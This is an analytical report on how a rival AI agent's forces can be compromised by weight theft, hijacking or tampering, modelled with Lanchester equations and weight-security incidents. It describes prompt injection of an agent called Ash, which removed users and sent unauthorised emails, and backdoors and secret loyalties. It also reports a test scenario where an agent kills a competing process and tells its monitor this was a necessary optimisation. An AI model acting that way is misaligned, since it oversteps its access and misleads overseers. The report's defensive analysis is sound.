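# Theft, hijacking and tampering: three ways to compromise an AI agent's forces

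## What an AI agent's forces are, and three ways to compromise them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by using tools to run programs, send messages, spend money or steer machines, often as many copies at once. Two agents can come into conflict because the companies or governments behind them are rivals, or because their own goals are incompatible. An agent's forces are everything it can use in such a conflict. They include its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The agent's forces also include its running copies, each with its own memory, task and access rights; its compute, the hardware that runs the copies and limits their number; the access rights themselves; and any equipment the agent controls.

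A rival can destroy these forces or compromise them without destroying anything. Theft means copying the weights, which gives the attacker a capability without depriving the owner of its own. Hijacking means taking command of the owner's copies or equipment. Tampering means secretly altering the weights, the training data or the software so that the owner's forces fail or serve the attacker.

Suppose two rival agents, Alder and Birch, each run a few thousand copies of themselves in their own data centres. Alder's copies guard its network, fly a fleet of patrol drones and hold the passwords to a regional power grid. If Birch copies Alder's weights, Alder still has its model, running copies, data centre, passwords and drones, and they all work. But Birch can now run Alder's model alongside its own, as far as Birch's hardware allows.

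If Birch instead takes command of the copies that fly the drones, Alder keeps its weights and can start new copies. But those drones move from Alder's fleet to Birch's until Alder cuts off the hijacked copies.

Or Birch secretly changes the drones' software so that they lose their targets whenever a certain radio signal is present. Alder's inventory is unchanged, and the drones still pass inspection and follow orders, so Alder plans around a fleet that will fail when Birch chooses.

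Birch could also burn down the hangar. Alder would then lose the drones, notice at once and have a fair idea who did it. Birch would gain no drones.

Destruction can happen entirely in software, where it sometimes benefits the attacker directly. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a test scenario in which an agent has to train a classifier on an overloaded machine that it shares with a data-processing script. When memory runs low, the agent kills the script, takes over the whole machine and tells its monitor that this was a necessary optimisation. The script has no goals of its own, and a scenario written for a test isn't evidence of how often agents behave this way. But it does show how killing a competitor's process can benefit an attacker by freeing hardware that both programs were using.

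### What two parties can hold at once

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) applies the term, which it takes from the economist Paul Romer, to trained models, because a developer can deploy one model to a single user or to a million with little extra cost or loss of quality. This is true of the weights but not fully true of running them, since every answer takes time on a chip. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) makes a better distinction, treating the model as non-rival and its use as rival where serving one more user consumes capacity or energy. Both data centres can therefore hold a full copy of Alder's weights, but the computing that turns them into action happens in one or the other.

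Compute is rival, meaning that two parties cannot use the same computing power at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that this is because chips have a finite throughput. Whoever physically holds the chips can shut everyone else out, for example by pulling the network cable or the power. Hackers can get in, but the holder can easily expel them after detecting the intrusion, for instance from unusual energy use. By contrast, once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost and nobody can take it back. The same paper rates how easily an owner can exclude others from each input to AI, with compute rated high, algorithms low and trained models medium. Medium seems a fair average for model weights, because an owner can guard them quite well until somebody copies them, but hardly at all afterwards.

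Running copies are rival. An AI can replicate itself over as many copies as its computing resources allow, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and might control robots as well. Two parties can each run copies of one model, but a particular copy is a single process with one memory and one set of permissions, so it can carry out only one of two conflicting orders. The rivalry applies to each act separately, so a hijacked copy might do Alder's chores all day and send Birch a report every night, and in that sense serve both. But Alder can no longer decide what the copy does when the two parties' interests conflict. Equipment is a simpler case, since a drone can only be in one place at a time.

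Access rights such as passwords can be copied, as weights can, so Birch and Alder can hold the same password at once. But Alder can cancel the password and issue a new one, and has no equivalent way to revoke a copied model.

A thief who takes only the weights also does not get the harness (the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools), the tools themselves or the capacity to serve users. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares how investors responded when Chinese developers released two strong models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. It concludes that customers buy a service in which the weights are one input. The paper is about publication and commerce, but its conclusion also applies to theft, because a thief ends up with the same kind of file as someone who downloads one.

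This difference separates theft from hijacking. After a theft, both sides can have all of what was taken, whereas only one side can command what was hijacked. Tampering is defined by secrecy and transfers nothing between the sides. If Alder discovers the altered drone software, it grounds and repairs the fleet, and Birch gains roughly what it would have from temporary destruction. Birch may well want to hide a theft or hijacking too, but neither depends on secrecy in the same way, because Birch still has the weights after Alder finds out, and a hijacked drone flies for Birch in full view.

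### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and possession

Information security has long sorted attacks by which of three properties they breach. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, integrity means that data and systems are free of unauthorised change, and availability means that they work when needed. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these categories to advanced AI, with an example of each: stealing a model's weights, backdooring a model, and knocking out a data centre with a flood of traffic. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal, like the radio signal in Birch's attack on the drones. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts attacks the same way, and notes that model extraction breaches confidentiality even while the system works normally. Theft therefore belongs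 under confidentiality, tampering under integrity and destruction under availability.

Hijacking doesn't fit clearly under confidentiality, integrity or availability. When Birch takes over Alder's drones, Alder's weights may stay secret and unaltered. Alder can't use the drones, which resembles a loss of availability, but the drones still work. The best case for filing hijacking under integrity is that the survey counts attacker-controlled outputs as an integrity failure. That fits an attacker who corrupts what a copy reads, but it fits poorly when an attacker logs in with a valid password and gives ordinary commands, because that attacker need not alter anything.

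Others have found the scheme too narrow for AI for different reasons. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) acknowledges that earlier work linked attacks on machine learning to the three properties, but argues that this research looks mostly at the model or the pipeline that produces it. It proposes asking whether an attack makes the whole system violate its operational objective. Both Alder's hijacked drones and a crashed drone would meet this test, so it does not separate a force that has failed from one that now serves the attacker.

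An older proposal comes closer. Donn Parker, a researcher at SRI International who had collected more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse, argued that three properties were too few and added authenticity, utility and possession. *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy* (Parker, 1995) illustrates possession with a burglary in which a gang steals every copy of a company's master files, including the backups, and demands a ransom. The files remain confidential because nobody has read them, nobody has changed them, and the company could get them back by paying, but it no longer holds them. *Possession* (Otto, 2025), a master's thesis on the idea, gives Parker's definition as "the holding, control, and ability to use information", and a hijack transfers control.

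Parker's category does not fit perfectly, because it also includes copying. He treats software piracy as a loss of possession, and by that standard the theft of weights is one too. But he distinguishes losing possession from losing exclusive possession, and notes that two or more people can possess the same authentic information at once. By that distinction, the owner loses possession in a hijack but only exclusive possession in a theft. Parker also points out that a thief can take possession of encrypted information without breaching its confidentiality. If Birch copied Alder's weights in encrypted form and had no key, it would hold a file but gain no capability, so this would not be theft as defined above. His scheme still leaves a gap, because he was writing about information, which does nothing by itself, whereas a hijacked copy goes on acting, possibly against its former owner.

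### Borderline cases

Real attacks do not always fit neatly into one class, and one technique, such as prompt injection, can serve several ends. It therefore helps to classify an attack by what the owner has lost at a given moment rather than by the technique used. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal (the person or organisation it works for). *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) traces this weakness to the way language models receive text. An agent takes in instructions and retrieved documents together, without the strict separation that conventional software enforces between code and data.

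*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes a test in which a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which the researcher did not own, to co-write a "constitution" for running a chat server. Ash's memory file linked to the constitution, which was in an online document that outsiders could edit. The researchers later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members. Ash removed people from the server. According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), it also tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails. This was a hijack, because the attack did not change the model's weights and the non-owner could steer Ash again by editing the document. But a planted document that goes unnoticed begins to resemble tampering.

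Security researchers often use "hijacking" more broadly. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes hijacking attacks as attempts to control an agent's behaviour, but also covers "context hijacking", in which an attacker tricks an agent into believing that it is in a relaxed setting where sharing private data is fine. An agent that leaks a secret this way has been deceived, but its owner still commands it.

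| Case | Class | Why | When the class changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation: the attacker trains its own model on the outputs of the owner's | Nearest to theft | The attacker gains similar abilities and the owner keeps its own, though no weights leave the owner's hands | Plain theft if the attacker obtains the weights themselves |
| Use of a stolen access key | Hijacking, if the attacker commands copies, compute or equipment with it | Command passes until the owner cancels the key | Theft if the attacker downloads weights; tampering if it secretly alters them |
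| Prompt injection | Hijacking, usually of one copy | The copy follows the attacker while its weights stay as they were | Theft if the copy sends out the weights; tampering if the text enters training data or software |
| A planted backdoor | Tampering | The owner goes on relying on a model that the attacker has altered | Hijacking once the signal gives the attacker command |
| A stolen copy that the attacker later retrains | Theft | Retraining changes only the attacker's copy | Tampering if the attacker puts the retrained model in place of the owner's |

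Banerjee and Aarne call the switch in the last row a model swap attack, and recommend that developers guard against it with checksums, short codes computed from a file that reveal any change to it. They divide what this report calls tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. A backdoor can do either. The most extreme form of subversion is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the model's stated principals. Unlike a backdoor, a secret loyalty needs no signal to set it off.

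### Striking second, and why a rival might prefer compromise

How much any of these losses matters depends partly on what the owner can still do afterwards. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that nuclear deterrence depends on "a capability to strike second", which means being able to hit back after absorbing the enemy's attack. Many people at the time assumed that two sides with nuclear weapons would deter each other automatically. But the number of weapons a side has before a war is a poor measure of its ability to strike second. Even with ten bombers at ten separate, heavily sheltered bases, Wohlstetter put each one's chance of surviving a massive missile attack at around one in a million. A retaliatory force has to operate stably and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past active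 defences, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation. Failure at any one of these is enough to defeat the deterrent. An AI agent's retaliatory capacity is likewise the forces it could still use to punish a rival after an attack, and it could lose that capacity with every machine intact. A hijack can break the chain of command, and a hidden fault can stop the forces from reaching or hitting their targets.

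An attacker has reasons to prefer compromising forces to destroying them openly. Theft and hijacking, unlike bombing a data centre, add to the attacker's own forces. A secret attack may also go unanswered, because the owner does not know it happened or cannot tell who did it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how states that want to stop a rival's AI project could escalate. They start with espionage, move to covert sabotage of weights, training data or chip factories, and turn to overt cyberattacks when staying covert proves too constraining. The paper compares the covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme.

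Secretly compromising an enemy's forces can also make an open attack more attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike as worth attempting once the prize exceeds V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is the probability that the strike disarms the other side, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If, for illustration, D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with an even chance of disarming the enemy needs a prize worth more than 102. If hidden tampering has already raised that chance to 90 per cent, the prize needs to be worth only about 12.

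Hardly any of this work is about AI agents fighting each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* is about states. *Strategic Preemption* is about developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, and it finds no credible second strike in that race. Most of the security research is about human attackers, including criminals and spies. Banerjee and Aarne list four likely attackers, only one of them an AI, and their main example of that one is a misaligned agent that interferes with the training of its successor. Even in *Agents of Chaos*, where one agent turned on others, a human had written the instructions.

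The technical findings carry over fairly safely, because copying a file produces the same file whoever does it. The strategic findings are less certain to carry over. Deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that a highly capable AI outside human control would do this, especially once it can replicate and secure its own compute. That doubt concerns states trying to deter an AI. Between two AI agents it would apply to both sides, though an agent that depends on one large data centre still has something a rival can threaten.

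## How each compromise changes the count of forces

A simple count shows most of the difference between theft, hijacking, tampering and outright destruction. In this report's own model, an agent's force is the number of copies it can run multiplied by the quality of each copy, meaning how much one copy can achieve in a conflict. The model's numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real system.

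Suppose Alder and Birch can each run 100 copies. Each of Alder's copies has quality 1 and each of Birch's has quality 0.5, so Alder's force is 100 and Birch's is 50. An agent's force includes every copy it can run, whether or not it is running, because an agent that still has its weights and machines can restart a crashed copy. For the same reason, an attack that destroys or seizes copies in this model also destroys or seizes the machines they run on.

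### Copies multiplied by quality

If Birch destroys 20 of Alder's copies, the count becomes 80 against 50. The gap falls from 50 to 30, a drop equal to the number of copies lost times their quality.

If Birch hijacks those 20 copies instead, the count becomes 80 against 70, and the gap falls to 10. Hijacking changes the gap by twice as much as destruction does, because Alder loses each copy and Birch gains it, provided the copies work as well for Birch as they did for Alder. If they work less well, the gap changes by the number of copies times their quality times (1 + e), where e is the share of its value that a seized copy keeps under Birch. When e = 0, the copies are useless to Birch, and hijacking changes the gap only as much as destruction does. If Birch commands the copies but Alder keeps the hardware, Alder can cut the power, start clean copies and return to 100 against 50.

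After a theft, Birch replaces its own model with Alder's on all its machines, and the count becomes 100 against 100. Theft multiplies the thief's force by the ratio of the stolen model's quality to its own, here 1 divided by 0.5, but the thief's compute limits the gain. If Birch could run only 10 copies, theft would raise its force from 5 to 10 and leave Alder far ahead, while with 200 copies its force would go from 100 to 200 and overtake Alder's. Once both sides run the same model, the balance equals the ratio of copies each can run, so the gap in compute between two rivals largely determines how much a theft helps the thief.

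That rule overstates the gain if the stolen model needs more hardware to run. If one copy of Alder's model needs as much hardware as two copies of Birch's, Birch can run only 50 copies, so its force stays at 50. The gain also shrinks if Birch lacks the harness and tools that Alder built around the model. If the stolen copies perform at only 70 per cent of the quality they had at Alder, Birch's force is 70 rather than 100.

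Under these rules, the theft closed the gap by 50 and each hijacked copy closes it by 2, so Birch would have to hijack 25 copies to match the theft. A thief that can run only 10 copies closes the gap by 5 through theft, less than it would by hijacking three copies. An attacker short of compute therefore gains more from hijacking, because it gets the machines along with the copies.

Tampering makes the count wrong. Suppose Alder has 100 copies and Birch has 50, and Birch plants a fault that will disable 20 of Alder's. Alder's inventory still shows 100, but Alder will fight with only 80. Alder loses as much force as if Birch had destroyed the 20 copies, but the loss is hidden, and mistaken beliefs about the balance of forces can themselves cause conflicts. If the fault instead puts the 20 copies under Birch's command, the balance becomes 80 against 70 when Birch gives the signal.

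### Lanchester's square law

Multiplying copies by quality makes 100 weak copies equal to 50 copies that are twice as good. Combat theory gives a reason to doubt this. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a pair of equations for two forces that wear each other down, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation of what follows from them. Let A and B be the numbers of Alder's and Birch's copies still working, and let a and b be the number of enemy copies that each one disables per unit of time. Alder loses copies at the rate bB, and Birch loses them at the rate aA:

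dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the fight. If it starts positive, it stays positive, so Alder's copies cannot run out first and Alder wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. In MacKay's example, a force with twice as many units beats one whose units are three times as effective, because two squared is four. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also has more units to lose.

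The square law enlarges the difference between hijacking and destruction. If each side starts with 100 copies of equal quality and Birch destroys 20 of its opponent's, the ratio of strengths is 100² to 80², or 1.56, in Birch's favour. If Birch hijacks those 20 instead, the ratio is 120² to 80², or 2.25. By plain count, the ratios would be 1.25 and 1.5.

The same conserved quantity gives the number of survivors if the two sides fight to the finish, as *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) explains. If both sides' copies are of equal quality, the number of survivors on the winning side is the square root of the difference between the squares of the two forces' sizes. After destroying 20 of Alder's copies, Birch would win with 60 of its 100 left. After hijacking 20, it would win with about 89 of its 120 left.

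When a force has units of mixed quality, its strength under the square law is the average effectiveness of its units times the square of their total number. Squaring the plain count instead is a mistake. MacKay describes a version of it in military teaching, in which instructors count a tank as, say, 30 soldiers, add up the total and then apply the square law. After the hijack in the original example, Birch has 120 copies, 100 of quality 0.5 and 20 of quality 1. Their average quality is 70/120, so Birch's strength is 70/120 × 120² = 8,400, while Alder's is 80² = 6,400. Birch is now ahead, although Alder still leads the plain count by 80 to 70.

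| What Birch does | Plain count, Alder against Birch | Strength under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 against 50 | 10,000 against 5,000 |
| Destroys 20 copies | 80 against 50 | 6,400 against 5,000 |
| Hijacks 20 copies | 80 against 70 | 6,400 against 8,400 |
| Steals the weights | 100 against 100 | 10,000 against 10,000 |
| Plants a fault in 20 copies | Looks like 100 against 50, fights as 80 against 50 | Looks like 10,000 against 5,000, fights as 6,400 to 8,000 against 5,000 |

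By plain count, Birch has to hijack 26 copies or destroy 51 to overtake Alder. Under the square law it needs to hijack only 15 or destroy 30.

The range for the planted fault comes from MacKay's formula for mixed forces. If the 20 faulty copies stay in the fight and draw Birch's fire, Alder has 100 copies of average quality 0.8, which gives it a strength of 8,000. But Birch knows which copies it tampered with and can ignore them, in which case Alder's strength falls back to 6,400.

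An attacker can also gain by splitting a force without disabling any of it. MacKay shows that if an enemy can divide a force into N equal groups and fight them one after another, the force's strength falls to 1/N of its original value. Tampering that cut the links between two halves of Alder's copies could therefore halve Alder's strength, which is about the same as losing 29 copies. This assumes the halves cannot fight at the same time. If both sides split evenly into two simultaneous battles, the outcome does not change.

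### When the square law holds

The square law applies when every unit can reach the enemy, each one aims at a live target and moves on to another when it succeeds, and losses build up steadily. Lanchester had aerial combat in mind. If units fire blindly into an area or pair off in duels, his linear law applies instead, and strength grows only in proportion to numbers. This gives the same result as multiplying copies by quality. MacKay adds that the linear law can apply even with aimed fire, when a few very effective units face a crowd of weak ones. The strong units never have to search for a target, and the crowd can't make full use of its numbers.

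Real battles support neither law very well. The Dupuy Institute, which maintains databases of historical battles, reports that the equations failed when researchers tested them on data from Kursk and the Ardennes. MacKay also finds the fit poor, but thinks this is to be expected because fighting of the kind the equations describe leaves little chance to collect accurate figures, and battles with good records tend to be a string of smaller engagements. Analysts who let the exponent vary have found very different values for different battles. One analysis of a range of battles, cited by MacKay, implies an exponent of 0.7, and some planners use 1.5 as a compromise between the two laws. At 0.7, the ratios from equal forces are 1.17 after destroying 20 copies and 1.33 after hijacking 20. At 1.5 they are 1.40 and 1.84. Hijacking gives the larger ratio at any exponent above zero, as long as the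 seized copies fight well for their new commander, but how much larger depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody knows for AI agents.

There is little evidence to settle how each compromise changes the count of forces. CNA (2024), a research organisation that advises the US Navy, notes that the world has never experienced full-scale cyberwarfare, and its analysts built a simplified computer model of cyber combat partly to make up for this. There is even less experience of conflict between AI agents.

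There are good reasons to expect the square law to fit poorly. An attack that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy within seconds, so losses could arrive all at once instead of steadily. One copy may be able to attack hundreds of machines at once, which breaks the assumption of one target at a time. An owner can also restart copies during the fight for as long as it has hardware. Copies also differ in importance, and losing the one that holds the passwords to the power grid could matter more to Alder than losing 20 that sort its email. The square law fits best where agents fight with equipment, such as two fleets of drones shooting at each other, because drones have to find targets and an agent can't restart one that has crashed.

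### Capture, defection and infection

The basic equations only remove units from the fight, whereas hijacking moves them to the other side. Some extensions allow for this. In *Extension of the Lanchester combat model to the Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Glavosits adds the capture of enemy weapons, because Ukraine has fought partly with equipment that Russian troops left behind. The extended model still has a conserved quantity that determines the winner, but that quantity is much more complicated than the difference of two squares.

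Capture on this scale has happened. About forty days into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Defence Blog's *Ukraine captures almost 1000 Russian armored vehicles* reported a count by researchers at the Oryx blog, who list only losses that they can confirm from photographs or video. The count included 168 main battle tanks, 263 armoured fighting vehicles and 89 artillery systems. The headline overstates the number of armoured vehicles, since the categories add up to 913 items and 210 of those are trucks.

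Capture can change the law itself, as a simple case worked out here for illustration shows. Suppose each side takes over every machine it defeats and loads its own model onto it. The total number of machines stays constant, and Alder's share grows at the rate aA − bB while Birch's shrinks at the same rate. The side with the larger product of numbers and effectiveness gains machines from the start and keeps gaining until it holds them all. The square law no longer applies, because the outcome depends on each side's count rather than the square of its count.

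Suppose Birch has 150 copies of quality 0.5 and Alder has 100 of quality 1. If both sides only destroy, Birch wins, with a strength of 11,250 against 10,000. If both capture, Alder wins, with 100 against 75. Quality matters more with capture because the better model takes machines faster and then runs on them. A single successful hijack therefore favours whoever carries it out, but if both sides can hijack at will, the conflict may favour the side with the better model over the side with more machines.

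*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) models a population of government supporters and rebel supporters, in which either side can control people who support the other. An attack moves people from one side's control to the other's, at a rate proportional to both the attacking and the defending force. In this model, the outcome does not depend on the initial size of the forces. The distinction between control and support also applies to AI copies. A copy that follows an injected instruction is under Birch's control, but its weights are still Alder's, and it may go back to working for Alder once the instruction is gone. The value of a hijack depends heavily on how long this control lasts.

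A defector can also add more to a side's strength than one fighter would. In *The Role of Influence Operations in a Counterinsurgency Battle*, Weaver models insurgents who change sides, help to recruit others, and make their new side more effective through their knowledge of where their former comrades are. Her figures are notional, and she assumes a linear effect because nobody knows the true one. But the mechanism applies readily to AI agents, since a hijacked copy may hold Alder's passwords, a map of its network and a record of its plans.

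Lanchester's equations give some idea of how much it might help to know where an enemy's forces are. In a 1962 version written for guerrilla war, hidden fighters aim at an exposed army that can only fire back into the general area where they are hiding. To match them, the army needs either soldiers who are twice as effective or about 41 per cent more soldiers. If a few hijacked copies showed Birch exactly where Alder's copies run, while Birch's own stayed hidden, Alder would be in the army's position, and e in the formula for hijacking would be well above 1.

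The value of e can also be low. A seized copy may refuse orders, follow them badly, or report back to Alder, which could make e negative and leave Birch worse off than if it had destroyed the copy. By plain count, 20 seized copies that work at half their old quality give 80 against 60. Under the square law, Birch overtakes Alder in the original example even if the 20 copies keep only about 17 per cent of their quality, because they still add to its numbers and draw fire that would otherwise hit Birch's own copies. That result fails if Alder can tell which copies are harmless and ignores them.

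The closest models to tampering concern malware. *Lanchester for Cyber* (Schramm and Gaver, 2013) combines Lanchester's equations with epidemiologists' equations for disease, so that malware spreads through a force while it fights. *Malware Epidemics Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (Draeger and Öttl, 2018) also models how self-replicating malware affects the outcome of a physical battle. Unlike this malware, a fault in a model's weights does not need to spread, because every copy has it from the moment it starts running. The owner therefore has no early cases to learn from and no healthy copies to isolate. *Modeling the effects of cyber operations on kinetic battles* (Yildiz, 2014) comes closer to a triggered backdoor because it treats some cyber operations as instant changes in fighting capability, such as when an attack disrupts communications or a repair restores them.

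### Whether copies and quality add up

The plain count also assumes that copies are additive, meaning that the hundredth copy adds as much as the first, which may well be false. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated drone swarms that fought each other, searched an area while losing members, or chased scattering targets. They found break points at which adding drones stops improving performance or even makes it worse, as crowding can in a search for food. A swarm can also fail if it falls below a minimum size. Intuition and simple calculation often could not predict these points. In the search task, letting drones share data with their neighbours changed how performance scaled with numbers. The simulated drones followed fixed rules, and the paper leaves comparison with real hardware for later work, so the results are only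 weak evidence of how copies of an AI model would behave.

If each extra copy adds less force than the one before, losing 20 copies matters less. Suppose that force grows with the square root of the number of copies, scaled so that 100 copies give a force of 100, and that Alder and Birch start with 100 copies each. Destroying 20 of Alder's copies then leaves Alder with a force of 89 against Birch's 100, and hijacking them leaves 89 against 110, so hijacking still moves the gap by nearly twice as much. Diminishing returns don't reduce the gain from theft, because theft improves the copies Birch already runs without adding any. But a small loss can be decisive if a task needs a minimum number of copies. If Alder needs 90 copies to watch every entrance to its network, losing 20 of 100 leaves some entrances unguarded.

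Whether one unit is a single copy or a team of ten shouldn't matter much. MacKay shows that grouping soldiers into sections or companies leaves the predicted winner unchanged, unless they gain something from fighting as a group. The split between fighting and support roles matters more. In a variant where some units support the others, MacKay finds that a force of fixed size is strongest when half its units are in support roles, if effectiveness rises in proportion to the number of support units per fighter. Moving more units from support to fighting beyond that point makes the force weaker.

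Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2019), in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, list other reasons why numbers and effectiveness alone do not determine the outcome of a battle. A force may be unable to tell live enemy units from other targets or to deploy all its units at once, and it may give up after a certain level of loss. An AI agent that can restart its copies might tolerate losses that would make an army give up, but it might also have a few machines it cannot do without.

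A single number for quality also leaves out a lot, because a model might be much better at breaking into systems than at defending them. Alder could test its own copies against each other, but it would only learn how they perform against Birch by fighting Birch. Under the square law, errors in quality matter less than errors in numbers. If Alder's copies are 20 per cent worse than it believes, its strength is 20 per cent lower than it believes, but if it has 20 per cent fewer copies, its strength is 36 per cent lower. This problem affects theft the least, because both sides then have the same model, and its quality cancels out if they run it equally well.

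### What the owner can still use to strike back

Alder can still retaliate after a large shift in the balance of forces if it keeps enough working copies. Suppose that 30 copies are enough to deter Birch from attacking. From a starting balance of 100 against 50, theft leads to 100 against 100, while hijacking 20 copies leads to 80 against 70. Alder can retaliate in either case, and Birch would have to hijack or destroy 71 copies to bring it below the threshold. The threshold can rise, however, if Birch uses seized copies to defend itself or studies a stolen model to find out how to stop Alder's copies.

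Faults are a greater danger to retaliation, and the danger depends on whether copies fail separately or together. Separate faults hardly matter to deterrence. Suppose each of Alder's 100 copies independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing when Alder needs it. On average 90 will work, and the actual number will usually be within a few copies of that. The chance of fewer than 30 working is less than one in 10⁴⁷.

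Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all the copies share a flaw that makes them fail together. The average is still 90 working copies, but nine times out of ten Alder has all 100, and one time in ten it has none and cannot retaliate. A count of forces, or even a careful estimate of how many copies will work on average, would be the same if each copy had a separate 10 per cent chance of failing. Copies of one model are especially exposed to shared flaws because they have the same weights and often run on the same software. If Birch planted the flaw, it may know that the flaw is there, while Alder knows at most that such a flaw is possible.

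Alder can reduce the risk by running 50 copies each of two different models. If each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of a flaw that disables all its copies, both fail together only 1 per cent of the time, and either one alone is enough to pass the threshold of 30. However, if the second model has a quality of only 0.8, Alder's force drops from 100 to 90. Shared flaws also reduce the benefit. If half of each model's 10 per cent risk comes from something they share, such as training data or the software that runs them, the chance of losing both rises to just over 5 per cent.

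The same reasoning applies to hijacking. It is sensible to assume that Birch takes 20 copies if it has to break into them one at a time, for example with a different stolen password for each. If it gets in through a flaw that all the copies share, it may be able to take all of them. Alder would then have nothing left to retaliate with, and if Birch could hold the copies and their machines, the count would be 0 against 150.

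## The case that theft is the gravest loss, and how far it depends on computing power

In the example of Alder and Birch, one successful theft closed the gap as much as hijacking 25 copies. People who regard theft as the gravest loss point to this sudden gain. A developer spends years and large sums to produce one file, and whoever copies it gets the result of all that work at once.

### The case for guarding weights first

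*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view. The report, from an American research institute, draws largely on interviews with 32 experts in AI and security. A rival that wants to build a leading model needs thousands of chips, huge amounts of data and many improvements in method, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival that steals one needs only the hardware to run it and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the network before training), which a thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens.

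The attacker also needs to succeed only once. RAND lists 38 distinct routes to a model's weights. If, for illustration, each had an independent 2 per cent chance of working in a given year, the chance that at least one worked would be 54 per cent. Once the weights are stolen, the owner cannot recall them. It may not know that a rival has them, because the original weights are still in place and the owner's copies run as before.

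RAND sorts attackers into five grades, from lowest to highest: amateurs; professional hackers who take easy opportunities; criminal syndicates and insiders; leading intelligence services on routine operations; and the best of those services on a top-priority target. Each grade has a matching security level, which describes what a developer would need to stop attackers of that grade. RAND concluded in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would take far more investment than developers seemed likely to make.

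RAND did not argue, however, that theft is worse than tampering. Its study set aside attacks on a model's integrity and availability, and it focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture. Many staff need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole file of weights, so a developer can restrict staff to an interface that lets them use the model without copying it.

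The size of the file also helps the defender. RAND estimated that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. Two terabytes would take about 44 hours to copy over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, and about six months if the owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced such limits in May 2025. Its security standard at the time was meant to stop most attackers but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, which matter most in a conflict between powerful rivals.

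Developers have since added protections as their models have become more dangerous to lose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company's measures included tighter access controls and encrypted checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model's weights. Encryption protects the stored files, but the developer's machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model. A list of measures also doesn't show which of RAND's grades of attacker a company could stop, and outsiders have little means of checking.

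### What attackers are known to have taken

Few thefts of leading models are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. Neither developer reported a break-in, and both leaks became known because somebody published the file. A rival that wanted a model for its own use would keep the theft secret, so the public cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens.

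Companies that host other firms' models may be easier targets than the developers. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers at the security firm Wiz got into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They reached what one researcher called millions of confidential items, including customers' models. They reported the flaws, and the three companies fixed them.

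In October 2026, intruders who were not researchers twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In the first breach, they used the company's own credentials to get into customers' accounts. Fireworks at first found no sign they had reached customers' models, but TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a later update that said the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. In the second breach, on 23 and 24 October, intruders came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that they reached tens of thousands of files. Inc. Russia reported that the company's 9 November statement listed model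 weights among the compromised data.

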